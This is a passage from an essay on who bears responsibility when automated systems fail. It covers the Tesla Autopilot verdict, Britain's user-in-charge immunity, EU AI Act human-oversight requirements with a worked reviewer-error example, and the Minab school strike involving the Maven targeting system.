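In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, but he had settled separately for an undisclosed sum. Although the jury held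 McGee about twice as responsible as Tesla, Tesla therefore faced a bill almost three times his nominal share.

The same law school's commentary suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer work on juries. One verdict is limited evidence for that, especially since the jury blamed the driver more than Tesla. The victims' position as bystanders probably mattered too. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver was a plaintiff and had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were only standing next to a parked car, and they would have received nothing from Tesla if the jury had blamed only McGee.

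### The case against the verdict

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) wrote that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that none would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The plaintiffs had named three missing features: software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. None was standard at the time. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that companies will stop offering new safety technology if offering one feature obliges them to offer several more.

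Florida law gives a court two tests for deciding whether a design is defective. Under the first, the court asks whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Under the second, it asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Both tests depend on what was foreseeable, and Tesla's position is weakest on that point. The company had the list of strikeouts, so a driver who gets 23 of them in three months is a foreseeable risk.

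The state-of-the-art argument is also weaker for one of the three features. The car already limited its cruise control to 45 miles an hour when it was not on a highway or limited-access road, so its software already drew roughly the distinction that the plaintiffs wanted it to use. Braking for a vehicle parked off the road was much harder, and the Chamber reasonably points out that it would have meant more braking for hazards that were not there.

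Tesla has a better point about causation. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign unaided. Another expert conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left the phone alone without Autopilot. But few people reach for the floor for long in a car that will leave the road if they do. The jury had to decide how much Autopilot affected McGee's choice to reach for the phone, which can't be tested directly.

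McGee described his own mistake on a recorded phone call within minutes of the crash, but the plaintiffs struggled to get the car's data. They hired an expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had argued that the data was a sideshow that prejudiced the jury. The dispute suggests one ordinary way blame can settle on an operator, since evidence of the operator's mistake is often easier to obtain than evidence of the machine's.

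The trial record includes a commercial in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". This is close to Elish's description of an operator who exists to absorb liability. But the commercial was promoting the software, and there is no evidence that McGee saw it or that Tesla designed the driver's role around lawsuits.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending. A Florida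 Senate bill that would have restricted such claims died in committee in March.

### Immunity for the user-in-charge

Juries and judges divide responsibility after an accident, when hindsight is strongest. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was meant to settle part of the question beforehand. Once a regulator authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is engaged. If the car then runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the user-in-charge generally commits no driving offence.

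Responsibility for how the car drives moves to an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer. The regulator can fine it, order it to correct problems or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result. Such an offence would have fitted the allegations about MCAS better than the US fraud charge did, because it connects the concealment to the deaths.

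The immunity covers only driving offences, so the user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness, and must be sober and qualified to drive. Compensation is governed by a separate 2018 law, which makes the insurer pay the victims first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore does not have to sue a software company.

The immunity applies only to authorised cars. McGee would not have had it, because Autopilot needed him to watch the road. Nor would Vasquez, whose job was to supervise a system still under test. People in the position Bainbridge described, who must monitor a machine that usually works, keep the full duties of a driver. Parliament protected those who have been told they may stop watching, which is defensible, since it would be odd to excuse a driver for ignoring a duty that still exists. But it means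 that whether customers can be prosecuted depends on whether the manufacturer chooses to seek authorisation. The Act does restrict marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

Driving that would send a human driver to prison may lead only to a regulatory fine if software did it and the company hid nothing. Some bereaved families will see that as a responsibility gap. The alternative is to convict a person who was legally allowed to read a newspaper while the software drove.

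Responsibility is hardest to divide at the handover. An authorised car may issue a "transition demand", telling the user to take control within a set period. The user's immunity lasts through that period and then normally ends, even if the user has not taken over. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to get ready, and requires the car to deal safely with a user who does not respond. It leaves the detailed rules to settle how long is enough for someone who has not looked at the road for an hour. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no court will have to decide the question before then.

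## Human oversight of AI systems

Britain's Act lets the person in an authorised car stop monitoring its driving. The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. It requires human oversight, which means that someone must be able to monitor, overrule and stop the system.

A person who oversees an AI system can catch errors before they hurt anyone. They can also be answerable for the errors that get through, which means having to explain them, put them right and perhaps accept a penalty.

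A person overseeing an automated system can remain answerable for its errors even when they can no longer catch them. Catching errors requires time, information and skill, which cost money every day, but a person can be held answerable just because their name is in a record. Suppose a clerk at a benefits office has to approve every decision that its software proposes. The workload doubles, and the clerk starts approving cases after a glance. The clerk now catches fewer errors but still initials every file, so when a family wrongly loses its income, the error is traced to the clerk. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers can see in their log that a person approved every case, but they don't learn of a missed error until someone complains.

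Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. However, it can be fair to hold people responsible for decisions they have not checked. A hospital's medical director answers for thousands of prescriptions without seeing them but, unlike a clerk, can hire staff, change the procedure or get rid of the software.

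*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must take part in every decision from one who monitors a running system and can step in, and counts only the second as oversight. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", which seems to require the first. A clerk who initials every decision might appear to satisfy that wording without overseeing anything. Gaube and colleagues are less strict and allow one radiologist both to use a diagnostic system and to oversee it, which is closer to how most workplaces would arrange it.

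### A reviewer who misses 400 errors a year

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer at a health insurer checks 400 AI recommendations a day. One per cent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those.

| | Per day | Per year of 250 working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations | 400 | 100,000 |
| Wrong | 4 | 1,000 |
| Wrong and caught | 2.4 | 600 |
| Wrong and missed | 1.6 | 400 |

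A reviewer who checks 400 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. If the chance of missing an error is 0.4 per cent per case and the misses are independent, the chance of a day without a miss is 0.996 to the power of 400, or about 20 per cent. Eventually a missed error will harm a patient, and an inquiry will find that the reviewer approved the case.

That finding is very weak evidence about the reviewer. A colleague who caught 90 per cent of the errors would still miss about 100 a year, so both are almost certain to miss some. To tell them apart, the insurer could slip 100 known errors into the normal flow of cases. The first reviewer would catch about 60, give or take five, and the second about 90. A reviewer can still deserve blame for a particular miss, for example if they had time to read the file and never opened it, but the blame then rests on how they handled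 the file, not on the miss itself.

Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. If this one overturns 2 per cent of the 396 correct recommendations, that adds about eight errors a day, more than three times as many as the reviewer catches. The review may still be worthwhile, because approving an unnecessary scan may do much less harm than refusing a necessary operation. To decide, the insurer needs to know how often the reviewer catches errors, how often the reviewer introduces them, and how much harm each kind of error does.

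A more accurate AI system would not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. If only one recommendation in a thousand were wrong, the reviewer would see an error about once every two and a half days and, based on Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Oversight can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects and overrides individual errors, or the person and the system together perform better than either alone.

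Human oversight depends on monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if signs of a problem reach the overseer, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act and have a useful action available. For example, a radiologist might check an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. If the display shows only the tool's probability score, the radiologist lacks the information needed to disagree with it. A radiologist who does disagree still needs permission to change the report and must do so before the patient's treatment starts.

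*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposed that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (which includes keeping their attention on the task), and intentions that fit the role. The 2026 framework builds on this proposal, and the table compares both with the AI Act.

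| Requirement | 2024 proposal | 2026 framework | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Epistemic access | Signs that are available, noticeable and interpretable | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Time | No separate condition | Timely signs; enough time to review | Not mentioned, unless "necessary support" includes it |
| Authority to stop the system | Causal power | Permission to act, and a feasible action | Overseers can override or stop the system; employers must give them authority |
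| Competence | Partly epistemic access | Relevant skills and expertise | Competence and training |
| Motivation | Fitting intentions; self-control | Willingness to intervene | Only awareness of over-reliance |

Each condition is necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A skilled reviewer who cannot overturn a recommendation prevents no harm. Motivation is easy to overlook because employers tend to assume it, but Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the system's output quickly. An insurer that pays its reviewers by the case, for example, gives them a reason not to examine each case closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers cannot stop an ill-intentioned overseer, but suggests that more satisfying and meaningful work would make good intentions more likely.

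Some errors are invisible to anyone who checks one case at a time. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how sick people were from how much their care had cost. Because less was spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. A nurse looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to suspect this, but an analyst comparing thousands of patients could find it. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time checking. Developers watch the system's results over weeks and redesign or retrain it, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

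The framework has less evidence behind it than its detail might suggest. Its developers applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped reveal gaps. They did not measure whether organisations that used it had fewer accidents.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

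- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

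The invented insurer could comply with much of this by training its reviewer, displaying the output clearly and providing an override button, and still miss 400 errors a year. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. A regulator could object that 72 seconds is too short for effective oversight, but would have to base that argument on the general word "effectively". According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

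Article 14 also does not specify who is responsible when an overseer misses an error. It regulates the conditions for catching errors and leaves the consequences of missing them to other laws, so a company could neglect those conditions and still try to blame the overseer.

None of these oversight duties applies yet, because an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. As National Law Review explains, the date for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems,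 on quality management. Companies therefore still have little official detail on what effective oversight would involve in practice.

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, make the requirement harder to meet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. An overseer cannot approve each step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps a minute. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people also oversee agents in advance, and argues that this is compatible with Article 14. An organisation might, for example, bar an agent from deleting records or spending more than a fixed sum. It would then have to decide who is responsible for those limits. The sensible choice would be whoever has the time and authority to set them, rather than the employee on shift.

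### Lessons from earlier disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, argues that AI developers are repeating mistakes that safety researchers have documented for decades. AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. The title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers.

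The paper describes six recurring problems. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, and assume that a system is safe if its parts are safe. In the sixth, "Kick the Can", designers and managers push difficult decisions down to operators and can then blame a bad result on misuse or a failure to follow procedure. This is the problem closest to Elish's moral crumple zone.

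In one example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, and people blame the nurse rather than the chatbot. The nurse's job has become checking the chatbot, and the nurse failed to catch the mistake. Kroll and colleagues object that the employer relied on the nurse's judgement instead of finding out whether the tool was suitable. The tool may also hide information the nurse needs to manage the risk.

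Whether the nurse deserves the blame depends on details the example leaves out. If the patient's allergy was printed in red at the top of the chart and the ward was quiet, missing it was a serious lapse, whether or not the nurse used a chatbot. If the nurse had thirty patients and the tool gave no reasons for its advice, most of the fault lies with whoever arranged the work. In either case, the hospital could help by having software check every recommendation against the allergy record before the nurse sees it. Kroll and colleagues quote a similar principle from 1915, when safety engineers wanted factory machines that would not run until the worker had taken the necessary precaution.

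The paper also shows that catching a problem does not help if the organisation can ignore it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a stress test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank changed the model's assumptions, and collapsed about two and a half years later after losses tied to rising rates. Appointing an official critic may not help much either. In team experiments, assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when their colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. An overseer whose objections are only logged is in a similar position.

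These lessons come from famous failures, so they have the same weakness as Elish's cases. Many organisations work in a rush without a disaster, and the paper does not compare them with the ones that failed. It also treats the Uber driver in Tempe as a moral crumple zone, although an attentive driver could probably have saved Elaine Herzberg. The six problems are a good list of things to look for, but finding one does not show that it caused an accident.

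### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the strike had killed at least 175 people, including scores of young children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and helped work out which unit should strike a target and how. According to The Decoder, Maven used Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

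Many people immediately blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. US Central Command, which directed the operation, declined to comment in March on whether AI had played a part. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error, and called the early speculation about AI wrong. But in September the American press reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI as causes, as summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

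The United States had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

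If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on a check that the supplier says was never its job. Semafor's sources and the investigators could then both be right, because the software may have worked as Palantir intended while people trusted it to do more. Salmon and colleagues would call the analyst's note an absent transaction, because it never reached the people choosing targets. Even an attentive officer could not have read the note by looking only at Maven's display.

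The number of targets probably mattered too. If a hypothetical twenty officers had split 1,000 targets and each worked twelve hours, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That might be long enough to look at a recent satellite image, but probably not to search unconnected databases for a note that nobody knew existed. Higher-level oversight had also been reduced. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, though a larger office might not have caught the error.

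Minab is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because early blame went to the technology and no individual operator was publicly blamed. Both the first and second functions of oversight failed. In July, an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. In late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials speaking to reporters, and the full findings could change how much of the error is attributed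 to the software, the staff or the databases.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

The 2019 note is also evidence for human checking. A person looked at the images, saw that the record was out of date and wrote this down seven years before the strike, but the military failed to pass the note on.

People can also be better than the machine at the task itself. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misidentify only about 6 per cent of objects, but a blurred image is hard for both, and somebody still has to work out which is right when they disagree. The figures are also old for a system of this kind. They are a reason to have people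 check Maven's output, but they do not show that a person checking a machine will do as well as one working alone.

Even the insurer's overworked reviewer catches 600 errors a year. These successes get little attention, because a patient who receives the right treatment has no reason to complain. Judging oversight only by the cases that end in an inquiry therefore underrates it.

Naming the person in charge can help too. Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with strong safety records spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. Each overseer could easily assume that the other had checked. If one person is named, that person has a reason to check carefully, and colleagues know whom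 to tell when something seems wrong.

But a name is unlikely to have this effect if the person can't change anything. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with no choice of action felt less responsible and less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. When the aim is to prevent harm, the researchers recommend that designers make sure overseers understand the situation and have a meaningful choice. At the insurer, this could mean letting the reviewer decide how many cases a day are manageable, and requiring any manager who raises that number to sign for the increase.
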